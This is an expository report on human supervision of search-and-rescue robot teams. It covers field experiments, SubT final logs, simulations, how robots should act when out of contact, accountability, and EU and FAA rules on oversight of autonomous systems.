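Alerts and better screens are worth having only if a robot team does better with a supervisor than without one. Robinson and colleagues, from Monash University and the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested whether it does, using real robots and Team CSIRO Data61's system.

The researchers began with recordings of four one-hour runs in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland, which the team had staged to replace the cancelled cave event. The supervisor drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes across all four runs, mainly to send them to new areas. Each run scored four points. Robots detected 14 of the 16 objects the team reported correctly, and the supervisor found the other two by studying the map. Nobody had run the same caves without a supervisor, so the recordings could not show how much the manual driving helped. But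 the robots needed so little help that the researchers thought the robots might manage with none.

### Twelve missions in Brisbane

The researchers then ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. They changed the course each day with fences, barriers and barrels, and hid 16 objects on it, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin. Two supervisors took part, each with about 100 hours of practice on the system. Every day, each supervised one mission and then watched the robots search the same course without steering them. Most missions used three robots, and two used four.

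In the missions without steering, nobody could redirect a robot or free one that had got stuck. The supervisor still checked every detection before reporting it, as in the SubT Challenge. The experiment therefore compares missions with and without steering, and a person took part in both.

With steering, the team found 90 of 96 objects. Without it, the published total is 81. The paper also lists the finds for each mission:

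| Course and supervisor | Found with steering | Found without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first supervisor | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second supervisor | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first supervisor | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second supervisor | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first supervisor | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second supervisor | 16 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 79, but the paper gives a total of 81. That total seems to include two objects that the supervisor confirmed just after time ran out in one mission without steering, although the paper describes them as not scored.

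One pair of missions accounts for seven of the 11 extra objects found with steering. On the second course, an added obstacle left only a narrow way into one section, and the first supervisor, unable to steer in that mission, had to watch the robots get stuck there. A supervisor said afterwards that driving one robot a little way past the obstacle, or setting a couple of waypoints, would probably have got it exploring again. On the same course, the second supervisor's robots found as many objects without steering as with it.

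Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72. Steering did better in only three of the six pairs and tied in the other three. Even if steering made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that all three pairs that differed would favour it.

With steering, the robots also covered 17,714 square metres instead of 15,937, about 11% more, and drove about 14% further. Staff had to stop a robot for safety twice with steering and three times without, too few stops to compare.

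The supervisors used directed autonomy for 70% of mission time. They drove robots by hand for about two minutes per mission, usually to get through a narrow gap or to reach an unexplored section before time ran out. They also kept a second robot near one that was going somewhere risky. Much of the benefit of supervision seems to come from a few such interventions, and the hard part is recognising when they are needed.

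### Sooner to the object, later to the screen

Steering got the robots to objects sooner, but supervisors who steered took longer to review and report what the robots found. A robot detected its first object after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds with steering and 3 minutes 2 seconds without. The supervisor then took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a detection with steering, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds without. Going from that first look to a scored report took another 1 minute 41 seconds with steering and 31 seconds without. Overall, the time from detection to scored report was about twice as long with steering.

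The mannequin, which stood in for a survivor, shows what this can mean. In the first mission with steering, a robot detected it after 43 seconds. The supervisor looked at the picture almost 11 minutes into the mission and reported it after nearly 14. In the matching mission without steering, the robots needed more than four minutes to find the mannequin, yet the supervisor had reported it before the eighth minute. Averaging the published times over all six pairs gives:

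| Average time into the mission | With steering | Without steering |
|---|---|---|
| A robot detects the mannequin | 3 min 12 s | 4 min 7 s |
| The supervisor looks at the picture | 6 min 13 s | 5 min 56 s |

The robots' lead of almost a minute had disappeared by the time a person saw the picture. The ten-minute wait in the first mission strongly affects this average. Excluding that pair, the supervisors saw the mannequin about half a minute sooner when they were steering.

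In that first mission the link was working, but the supervisor's information about the mannequin was ten minutes out of date. Putting possible survivors at the top of the list would be a simple remedy, at least when the robot's software can recognise them.

The supervisors rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they were steering. One admitted stepping in more often on a day when trouble with the robots had put them in a bad mood. Another could not tell from the base station when a motor had failed, except by noticing that the robot had not moved.

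Both supervisors thought more highly of the robots after watching them work alone. One concluded that it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". That supervisor also recalled an earlier cave run in which the supervisors lost confidence in the robots, took manual control and rolled them over, damaging the hardware.

### How far the Brisbane result carries

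The team had placed radio modules along the course beforehand, because the robots could not yet decide for themselves where to drop them. The robots could communicate reasonably well throughout, so the experiment does not cover long delays. The missions without steering come closest to a team out of contact, since nobody could change what the robots were doing, but the robots' findings still reached the supervisor by radio within the 30 minutes. A real team out of contact would also have to spend time on return events.

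The mission with steering always came first, so the supervisors had already seen the same objects in the same places when they reviewed pictures from the mission without steering. This probably explains some of their speed. The order may also have narrowed the gap in finds over the three days. The supervisors said they would step in less as they came to trust the robots, and on the third day there were 31 finds with steering and 30 without.

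The rules also gave the missions with steering a small advantage unrelated to steering. In those missions, a supervisor could correct the position or type of an object before reporting it, while in the missions without steering, the supervisor could only accept or reject what the robot had sent. One supervisor believed that being able to make corrections had earned at least one point.

A member of staff walked behind each robot with an emergency stop, and one supervisor said this removed the worry about damage. Supervisors working after an earthquake could not count on that safeguard. Both supervisors were also experts. In Jiang and colleagues' simulator study, help from novices brought no detectable gain, so a less practised supervisor might not have found the extra objects in Brisbane.

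### The supervisor's hour in the SubT final

In the SubT final, eight teams competed on a course they did not know. Team CERBERUS and Team CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 of 40 points, followed by Team MARBLE with 18 and Team Explorer with 17. CERBERUS won the tie-break because it had scored its last point earlier. According to Tranzatto and colleagues, CERBERUS scored that point with more than a minute left, and CSIRO Data61 scored its last with less than 30 seconds left. That difference decided a $2 million prize, but it does not show which team had the better way of supervising its robots.

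*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) contains a minute-by-minute log of Team MARBLE's run. The team, from the University of Colorado, sent in only four robots, two walking and two wheeled, so that its supervisor could keep up.

| Time (min:s) | What the supervisor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start to 11:32 | Drove the four robots in, one at a time | All on the course |
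| 3:02–7:02 | Drove a walking robot through a narrow cave passage | Two points |
| 21:54–31:52 | Drove the other walking robot through fog, and ordered it home three times | Six points |
| 35:04–35:28 | Turned a wheeled robot away from the exit | Precaution |
| 39:24–42:44 | Tried to drive a walking robot down some stairs | Failed because the link kept dropping |
| 49:40–50:01 | Turned the other wheeled robot away from the exit | Precaution |
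| Last five minutes | Searched stored pictures for missed objects | One point |

The paper's table reverses the points that its text gives for the cave passage and the fog, and this report follows the text. The supervisor also ordered a wheeled robot to drop two radio modules, and otherwise left the robots to explore on their own.

Driving through the passage and the fog took 14 minutes and opened up areas where the team scored eight of its 18 points. The robots' planning software could not find a way through the fog, but the supervisor could, using only about one compressed picture a second from the robot. The team had added this video during the final after noticing spare network capacity. Four of the team's points came from objects that the robots' detectors missed but the supervisor saw in the live pictures.

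Launches and interventions together kept the supervisor at the controls for about 21 minutes of the hour. Between 17:23 and 35:51, which included the ten minutes in the fog, the team scored only one point. Three more objects appeared in data that reached the base station, but the supervisor was too busy to notice them.

Team CERBERUS also went a long time without scoring, from minute 15 to minute 33, but for a different reason. The team had set its gas detectors to report carbon dioxide at 1,500 parts per million, half the level DARPA had specified, so that robots would notice a leak from further away. Between minutes 10 and 15, one robot sent 30 gas reports, many of them updates on the same leak. The supervisor worked through the reports in order of arrival while also directing the other robots. A second robot sent another 11 gas reports between minutes 37 and 42.

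In the last seven minutes, the CERBERUS supervisor gave the robots no new goals and only decided which finds to report. The team used all 45 of its permitted reports and scored 23 points. Its four walking robots operated for only about half of their time on the course. The published figures do not distinguish stuck robots from those waiting for an order, so it is unclear how much of the lost time the supervisor could have prevented.

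The team also lost a drone for the rest of the run. With 18 minutes left, the team launched the drone to explore the upper part of a cavern. Nobody had marked the staging area as off limits, so the drone started exploring that instead, and a safety pilot had to land it.

Team CSIRO Data61 had prepared for too many reports. Robinson and colleagues explain that software on each robot tracked where the robot had already seen an object and merged sightings of the same object before sending them. This let the detectors stay sensitive without flooding the supervisor.

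The logs of CERBERUS and MARBLE suggest that a supervisor can run out of attention even with only four robots and a link that mostly works. The problem would probably be worse for a supervisor whose robots reconnect in bursts.

### What robots did out of contact

CERBERUS deliberately let its robots leave radio range. The supervisor gave each robot 5 to 13 minutes to explore before it had to come back. The trip back could take as long as the trip out, so a robot might be away for up to 26 minutes. Tranzatto and colleagues believe these short trips worked better than sending robots off for most of the hour, because the supervisor could check what the robots had found and redirect them. They acknowledge that this gave the supervisor more to do.

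The preliminary runs allow a rough comparison between letting robots leave radio range and keeping them in it. On the first day, CERBERUS let one robot explore beyond radio range, and the team scored seven points. That robot later caught a foot in a railway track and shut down. On the second day, the team kept all its robots in range to protect them for the final. They explored less ground and scored six points. The one-point difference means little because DARPA had changed the course overnight and the team had adjusted its software. The reduced exploration is easier to attribute to the range limit, since robots that must stay in range cannot follow a passage beyond it.

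MARBLE lost points when three objects came into view of its robots in places where the robots could not communicate with the base station. The robots' detectors did not recognise the objects, and the supervisor could not identify them because no pictures got through. If the team had scored these three and the three that its supervisor overlooked, it would have had 24 points, one more than the winners.

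This is an argument for robots to bring back pictures as well as lists of detections. If R3 returns to the beacon and reports only what its software recognised, the supervisor cannot find what the software missed. But every extra picture gives the supervisor more to look through, and MARBLE's supervisor got through the stored pictures only at the very end.

MARBLE lost three minutes on a failed attempt at the stairs, where the supervisor was driving a walking robot by hand over an intermittent link. At about the same time, the team's other walking robot slipped on a wet-looking rock surface, fell and could not right itself. A wheeled robot had broken down with a hardware fault three minutes earlier. These two losses left the team with two working robots for the last 20 minutes.

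The worst loss from a broken link in the SubT final was probably Team CoSTAR's 22 unsent reports, but it happened in a preliminary run and did not affect the final ranking.

These absences were all shorter than those in the example mission. R2 needs half an hour to drive from its search area to the beacon, so a 13-minute budget would not get it halfway. In 2015, Jason Gregory, later a co-author of the alert framework, and his colleagues described US Army Research Laboratory field experiments that addressed this kind of setting more directly. They equipped two types of ground robot to gather information after a disaster when communication was uncertain, and built an interface for a person to divide up the tasks. They presented their results as preliminary.

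### When the supervisor is a program

Simulations can cover many more missions than field trials, but the "supervisor" in them is not always a person. In *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2026), it is a program that keeps a shared map and assigns tasks by auction. These simulations therefore can't show how a person copes with the work, but they do help separate a supervisor's role in passing on what other robots have seen from its role in deciding which robot goes where.

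The researchers ran four robots for 300 time steps on 216 simulated maps with 20 victims and a spreading fire. They compared robots that used only their own observations, robots that shared a map, and robots that shared a map and also took orders from the program. Overlap in the table is 0 if no two robots saw the same ground and 1 if every robot saw all of it.

| Team | Missions in which the robots found every surviving victim | Overlap |
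|---|---|---|
| Own observations only | 50.5% | 0.62 |
| Shared map | 75.9% | 0.46 |
| Shared map and assigned tasks | 91.7% | 0.36 |

Sharing the map brought a gain of about 25 percentage points, and assigning tasks added about 16 more. The measure excludes victims killed by the fire, so a team could complete the search without finding everyone who was there at the start.

These gains depend on constant contact. Every robot sent its observations to the program at every step, and the program intervened about 51 times per mission, or at least once every six steps on average. Robots out of contact with the base station and each other resemble the first row of the table. If they meet on a schedule, as in the ring of meetings, they get some of the benefit of a shared map even though the supervisor cannot reach them. This is a reason to plan rendezvous between robots as well as return events.

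In a second experiment, which approach did better depended on the measure. Only one robot in a mixed team of four could lead victims to an exit. With the program in charge, the team explored faster but rescued an average of 2.21 of 10 victims, compared with 2.83 when the robots worked independently. Dimša and colleagues suggest having the program consider rescue workload when it assigns tasks. The Brisbane missions and the SubT final were scored on objects found, so their scores could not reveal a problem like this.

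### Broken links in real disasters

In real disasters, people have mostly driven robots by hand, so one source of failure is the driver's own mistakes. According to Robinson and colleagues, Robin Murphy, an American researcher who has studied robots at many disasters, found that human operators contribute to more than half of robot failures. This figure doesn't count the failures that drivers prevented, so it doesn't show that people make robots less reliable overall. It also comes from work in which people controlled robots much more closely than a supervisor using priority areas would.

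Operators can also lose the link to a robot entirely. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, a tracked robot called Quince surveyed the reactor buildings, where radiation was too high for people to stay long. Its drivers controlled it through a communication cable because thick concrete walls block radio. In October 2011 the cable failed while Quince was inside the Unit 2 building, and the drivers had to abandon it there.

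A cable keeps a robot connected where walls block radio signals, but it can snag or break, and a teleoperated robot is lost when its cable fails. This is the main practical reason to give a rescue robot some autonomy even when a person intends to drive it.

The snake robots in Venezuela had much less cable to lose, but they could search only a much smaller area. The repeaters at the German chemical plant worked because the task force knew exactly which building the robot would enter. A supervisor with four robots spread across a district cannot prepare every route this way.

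Information may arrive late even when no robot is lost. Thomas Manzini, Robin Murphy and colleagues studied drone flights after Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022. In the first four days, nine drone teams flew 34 missions for the state and collected 636 gigabytes of data. The teams had access to six wireless networks but still had to carry the data by hand to the nearest working emergency operations centre before agencies could use it.

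The amount of data explains much of the delay. An average mission produced almost 19 gigabytes, which would take more than four hours to send at ten megabits per second. The drones had come back safely and their pilots had the pictures, but the pictures kept getting older until somebody drove them to the people deciding where to send help.

A supervisor of ground robots could face the same delay if R2's pictures take longer to send than its visit to the beacon lasts. If R2 first sent a short summary and the few pictures most likely to show a person, the supervisor could act before the rest arrived. R2's software would have to choose those pictures, and MARBLE's run shows that such software can overlook an object that a person would have noticed.

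## Who decides when the supervisor cannot be reached

Software that picks which of R2's pictures to send first also influences where rescuers dig first. This is one reason researchers and agencies insist that a person stay in command, although that person may be unreachable for an hour when the software has to choose.

### The argument for human control

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Decisions in a rescue mission affect who lives and who dies.
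2. Such decisions need someone who can weigh the risks and answer for the result.
3. Only a person can do both, so a person must stay in command.

Some decisions in a mission don't affect lives. It rarely matters which side of a rubble heap R3 drives round, and if R3 asked for approval of one such choice a minute, a 55-minute search would produce 55 requests. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, divide decisions by their consequences. They think software is well suited to filtering information and to jobs such as avoiding collisions, where there is no time to ask, but that choosing an action with important consequences usually needs human oversight.

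Nobody can always tell in advance which choices will matter. R3 picked up tapping at 10:15 because it happened to be near a particular roof. The supervisor's decision at nine o'clock to send one robot to the school and another to the warehouses may have affected who survives more than anything the robots chose later. So the point about lives holds, but it applies at least as much to the orders given at the base station as to what happens out of contact.

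People are better than software at weighing some risks but not others. Software can work out more reliably than a tired supervisor whether R3's battery will last to the beacon. Al-Hussaini and colleagues consider human control mandatory in disaster relief, but they also expect supervisors under stress to give wrong, slow or ill-advised commands. However, no calculation can establish how much danger to one trapped person is acceptable to find another sooner. A person has to make that judgement, even if software then applies it.

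Answering for the result does not depend on skill. An incident commander can explain a decision to a family or an inquiry and can lose their job over it, which a robot cannot do however good its judgement becomes. This is the strongest part of the argument for requiring human approval, but it shows only that some person must be answerable, not that this person must approve each robot action.

### Approval in name only

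The main objection is that a supervisor whose information is half an hour old does not really control anything. Suppose R3 needs permission to drive under a leaning wall and passes the request to another robot. That robot drives for 30 minutes to reach the supervisor, who takes five minutes to decide, and the answer takes another 30 minutes to get back. An aftershock could have shifted the wall in those 65 minutes, so the approval may be out of date when it arrives.

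An approval is meaningful only if the supervisor might have refused and a refusal could still have changed what happened. Some late approvals meet both conditions. If a supervisor decides that a half-hour-old picture shows a person and not a heap of clothes, that judgment is usually still correct and useful. Late approval works much better for judging what a robot found than for judging what it should do next.

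The main reply to the objection is that the supervisor decides in advance, by setting priorities, limits and conditions. If the order forbids R3 to drive under any wall that leans more than five degrees, R3 measures the wall when it gets there, so the rule does not go out of date as the approval did. The supervisor still made the decision, without three other robots waiting.

I think setting a robot's rules in advance counts as a human decision only if someone has actually thought about the rules. A supervisor who accepts the software's standard settings for four robots in five minutes has decided in name only. Setting rules in advance does allow more time for thought. Before an earthquake, an agency can spend months debating with engineers what wall angle a rule should use.

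Rules written in advance also commit people to choices they might not make during a disaster. A supervisor who hears someone crying for help may want to break a rule that seemed sensible in the office. Sometimes the rule is better because its writers were not frightened, but the supervisor's fear can also reflect something they left out. A robot that is out of contact will follow the rule in either case.

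### Three forms of control

Much of the disagreement about human control comes from using one phrase for three different things.

| Form of control | What it requires | What remains out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each act | A message in both directions before the act | Only acts that can wait until the robot has been back in range |
| Being able to intervene | A live link and someone watching | Only a messenger, who will usually arrive too late |
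| Setting rules beforehand | Contact before departure | Everything the rules cover |

As an example of intervention, Barnes and colleagues cite a missile defence system that an operator can override until a critical time limit, after which it acts automatically. Like the veto that Petersen and von Stryk describe, this arrangement keeps a person in control only while the link works.

They also describe arrangements in which the operator sets a contract with the software before the mission that specifies which of them decides in which circumstances. An instruction set can do the same by letting R3 choose its own route, requiring it to drive around leaning walls, and forbidding it to move rubble near a person until the supervisor has seen a picture.

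The US military has a rule for losing contact with semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. Under a 2012 Department of Defense directive, which Barnes and colleagues quote, a weapon that loses communications must not select and attack targets that an authorised person has not already selected.

Rescue teams could borrow this for irreversible acts, such as cutting a beam or opening a valve like the one at the German chemical plant. But doing nothing when in doubt is a much better rule for weapons than for rescue, because a weapon that does not fire usually does no harm, whereas a rescue robot that does nothing may leave someone to die.

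### When a robot asks and nobody answers

In MoRoCo, Tian and colleagues define two requests that a robot can make of a supervisor. It can ask the supervisor to confirm an action or a detection. The robot's data travels to any supervisor, and the request ends when the data comes back with that supervisor's changes. The robot can also ask for direct assistance, which requires a relay chain for a set time.

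A confirmation request, as defined, has no expiry time. This causes little trouble if robots meet every few minutes, but in a ruined district the answer might take hours, or never come because the messenger broke down. R3 cannot tell these cases from a supervisor who is still thinking. Every request therefore needs a deadline and a default action (wait, return or proceed) for the robot to take if the deadline passes without an answer.

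Suppose R3 finds a door jammed by debris, with an unsearched room behind it. Pushing the door open would save 30 minutes of searching by another route. If the door is holding up the ceiling, R3 will be destroyed, which costs the team the 300 minutes of work it has left. If the chance of that is one in 50, the expected gain from pushing, in minutes, is

0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 300 = 23.4

so R3 should proceed. If the chance is one in ten, the result is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 300 = −3, and R3 should leave the door alone. Returning to ask makes no sense in either case, because the drive to the beacon and back takes 50 minutes and the answer is worth at most 30.

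If someone may be lying behind the door, the ceiling could fall and kill them, so the choice can no longer be judged in minutes of robot time. The robot should then return with the pictures by default, because delivering them is now more valuable.

Waiting is a good default only in some cases, such as when a robot is at the edge of radio range, where the link may come back in a minute, or is due to meet another robot on the spot. A robot deep in the district with no messenger on the way would stand still until its battery ran low. It is usually better for that robot to leave the door, search elsewhere and pass its question to the next robot it meets.

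The software should never record silence as agreement. If R3 pushes the door after its deadline, its log should show that it followed the default the supervisor chose at 9:00, not that the supervisor approved the push at 10:40. Anyone who later has to work out what went wrong will need to know the difference.

### Case one: a survivor, and a return that is due

R4 is searching along the river. At 10:50 it finds a woman trapped under a collapsed porch, and she answers when it plays a greeting. R4 is 30 minutes from the beacon and due there at 11:30, so it has to leave by 11:00. Should it stay with her or go to the beacon to report that it found her?

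If R4 stays, nobody knows about her. The supervisor begins to worry at 11:30, waits 20 minutes in case R4 is just late, and then sends R2 to look. R2 drives for 30 minutes, searches for 10 and drives back for 30, so the supervisor learns about her at 13:00. If rescuers then need 40 minutes to reach her, they arrive at 13:40.

If R4 leaves at once, the news reaches the supervisor at 11:20. R4 could spend two minutes at the beacon and be back with the woman at the porch at 11:52, shortly before the rescuers arrive. Suppose instead that R4 is due to meet R2 at 11:05, at a place five minutes' drive from the porch and 25 minutes from the beacon. R4 can then stay with her until 11:00, hand over the news to R2 in two minutes and go back to her.

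| What R4 does | News reaches the supervisor | Rescuers arrive | She is alone for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 13:00 | 13:40 | No time |
| Drives to the beacon and comes back | 11:20 | 12:00 | 62 minutes |
| Hands the news to R2 and comes back | 11:32 | 12:12 | 12 minutes |

Staying would delay her rescue by an hour and 40 minutes. That could be right only if R4 can help her more than the delay would harm her, and most search robots can do little except talk. A person without a radio would also have to leave, though leaving looks cruel when she has just heard a voice and now watches the robot drive away.

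The choice between the other two is closer. Meeting R2 delays the rescuers by 12 minutes but spares her 50 minutes alone. If she is bleeding, the 12 minutes matter more. R4 may also find nobody at the meeting place, in which case it has lost time and still has to drive to the beacon.

Nearly all of this could have been settled beforehand. The supervisor, the incident commander and a doctor could have agreed on an order like this:

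> If you find a living person, record the position and take pictures. Play the message. Then take the news to the beacon, or to a robot you are due to meet if that delays the news by no more than 15 minutes. Do not wait for your return time.

They could also have recorded the message, which should tell her that the robot is going to get help, without promising a time nobody can guarantee. They could have added exceptions for things R4 can measure, such as rising water. If the porch will flood before anyone can arrive and R4 carries a life jacket, it should leave the jacket with her before it goes.

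The group could not have known in advance how frightened this woman would be, or whether she would stop calling out once she was alone. A supervisor on a live link might have noticed something in her voice and told R4 to stay a few more minutes, and no order written at nine o'clock can make up for losing that chance.

### Case two: two signs of life and battery for one

R3 has recorded tapping from a house and a patch of heat behind a clinic wall. It has 50 minutes of driving left. A closer look at either place takes 20 minutes, and the drive back to the beacon from either takes 30. If it checks both, it stops 20 minutes short of the beacon with both reports undelivered, which is probably the worst outcome.

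As an invented example, suppose there is a 60% chance that one person is alive in a house and a 30% chance that four people are alive in a clinic. The clinic's roof has come down in heavy slabs, so pinpointing the people there would raise their chance of rescue by only ten percentage points, compared with 50 in the house. A rule that sends the robot where it expects the most survivors would choose the clinic, while a rule that maximizes the expected number of additional rescues would choose the house.

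| Rule | House | Clinic | R3 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go where someone is most likely to be alive | 0.6 | 0.3 | House |
| Go where the most people may be alive | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | Clinic |
| Go where a check should save the most people | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 | House |

The last rule seems the best of the three because it counts what the visit would achieve, but it also needs the most information. R3 can measure heat and sound, but it lacks information that rescuers have, such as how many patients the clinic had that morning and how long heavy slabs take to lift. If lifting gear is already on its way and a check at the clinic would help by 30 percentage points instead of 10, the clinic's figure becomes 0.36 and R3 should go there.

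Some people would object to all three rules because they think the person in the house has as strong a claim to help as each person in the clinic, and that the choice should not depend on how many people are in each place. They might prefer a coin toss or a lottery. I doubt that many incident commanders would choose such a rule, but if one did, R3 could follow it, and a person would have chosen it.

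A fourth option is to check neither place. If R3 drives straight home, both reports arrive 20 minutes earlier, and the supervisor can send a robot with a full battery to each place. This is clearly better if rescuers are standing ready. If they are all busy until noon, a 20-minute delay does no harm, and R3 should check one of the places first.

The supervisor could have settled the rule beforehand, along with the number of people expected in each large building, when rescuers will be free, and what to do in a tie, but could not have known about the tapping or the heat. The supervisor still makes the moral choice by choosing the rule and the figures that go into it, and R3 supplies the measurements. I think that is about as much human control as the situation allows, and much more than a late approval would give.

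### Who answers when it goes wrong

Suppose R3 checks the house, the tapping turns out to be a loose pipe, and two people die in the clinic. An inquiry would need to know whether R3 followed its order and whether the order was reasonable given what people knew when they wrote it.

If R3 followed a sensible rule and the outcome was bad luck, nobody may be to blame. The agency still owes the families an explanation, and the incident commander is the obvious person to give it. If the order had a gap that a careful person would have noticed, the supervisor is partly responsible, but so is whoever gave one person five minutes to write orders for four robots. If R3 drove to the house although its order directed it to the clinic, the inquiry should look at the manufacturer or the people who maintained the software.

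Barnes and colleagues compare software agents to soldiers, who are subordinate to a commander and may show initiative as long as they understand the intent of their orders. The comparison fits how a robot should behave but not who is responsible for what it does. A soldier who shows initiative takes on some responsibility for it, whereas responsibility for a robot's initiative stays entirely with the people who built it, wrote its rules or sent it out.

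The supervisor may take all the blame just because their name is on the order. It is unfair to hold someone responsible for a choice they could neither see nor stop, unless they accepted the rule behind it knowing what it might lead to. It also makes missions worse, since supervisors who expect to be blamed will probably keep their robots close to the beacon. Barnes and colleagues expect the public to be far less forgiving, at least at first, of deaths caused by computer errors than of deaths caused by the same mistakes by people, which adds to the pressure on supervisors.

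Each order should carry the supervisor's name as well as the time stamp that guards against stale orders, and each robot should log which condition triggered each action. Robots should also copy their logs to one another whenever they meet, so that the records survive if a robot is lost.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes the person responsible for drone flights from the pilot. A police or fire department that wants to fly beyond the pilot's sight under an FAA waiver must name a "Responsible Person". In the FAA's *Part 107 PSO SO Checklist*, this person accepts direct responsibility for safety and agrees to make the pilot and observers comply with the waiver's conditions. That seems a good model for ground robots too, because before a disaster happens, the department has named someone with the authority to insist on training and decent rules.

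### The law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them during use, and can step in or stop them. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities, and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. Search robots as such are not on the list.

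Software that ranks R3's two signs of life so that a fire brigade knows where to dig first would therefore probably count as high-risk, while software that only maps a warehouse probably would not. A robot's AI can also fall under the duty if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check. This might include some collision-avoidance systems.

An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duty to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). An earthquake team can therefore send out such a system in 2026 without meeting the duty.

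It is hard to predict how the oversight duty will apply to robots out of contact. A stop button does not work if its signal cannot reach the robot. But the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and a regulator could accept limits and return times in the instruction set as meeting that requirement. A stricter regulator could decide that people cannot oversee a robot they have no way of stopping.

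### American rules for drones that lose the link

The FAA's rules cover aircraft, so they would not apply to R1 to R4, which drive. They are much more specific than the AI Act about lost contact with drones. Under the waiver with the Responsible Person, the pilot must program the drone before take-off to return home if the signal is lost or disrupted for more than five seconds. The drone must also stay within one statute mile (1.6 kilometres) of the pilot, which is not far enough to cross the district in the example mission.

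The FAA has therefore chosen the default itself, which is for the drone to return. A drone flying at ten metres per second would travel about 50 metres after losing the signal before turning back. Unlike Team CERBERUS's ground robots in the SubT final, a drone under this waiver could not search while out of contact, so neither of the two cases could arise in the same form.

Returning is not always safe either. The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information* warns applicants who want to fly over moving vehicles that an automatic return may take the drone over people and endanger other aircraft. An older waiver for first responders, now closed to new applicants, addressed part of this risk by requiring the return route to avoid highly congested areas, according to the FAA's *FR BVLOS 91.113 Waiver Guide*. The newer checklist instead limits the return altitude, which must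 clear every obstruction on the way but be no more than 200 feet above the tallest one or 400 feet above the ground, whichever is lower.

"Home" may also have moved. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), a Q&A about a separate waiver for public agencies, cautions people who fly drones from a moving vehicle to update the return settings often. The same advice would suit a base station that follows the rescuers into a district.

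That waiver assumes one pilot for each drone. An agency that wants one person to fly several has to apply separately, and the FAA judges each case. Volunteer search teams typically cannot use the waiver and have to apply under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones. In an emergency, an agency that already holds the waiver can ask an FAA support centre for permission to exceed its limits. Police departments were still receiving waivers one by one in 2026, according to the FAA's list of *waivers issued*.

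After Hurricane Helene, drones found blocked roads and landslides quickly, but the requirement to keep them in sight held back many of the most useful flights, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These included flights along flooded highways and to cut-off communities.

The FAA has proposed new rules, Part 108, that would let drones routinely fly beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage and have procedures for losing contact with a drone. As described there, the proposal would give operators more choice than the five-second rule does over what a drone does by default when contact is lost. The FAA would still judge flights with several drones case by case. Operators under the stricter of two types of permission would need an operations supervisor, responsible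 for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the proposal would also ban manual control by a pilot and end new waivers under Part 107 for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The firm reports that industry groups objected to both changes. For a disaster team, the ban would rule out the kind of brief intervention that got a robot through the fog in the SubT final.

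The final version of the FAA's Part 108 rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until it takes effect, an American team needs the FAA's permission, case by case, for one supervisor to direct four drones beyond sight.
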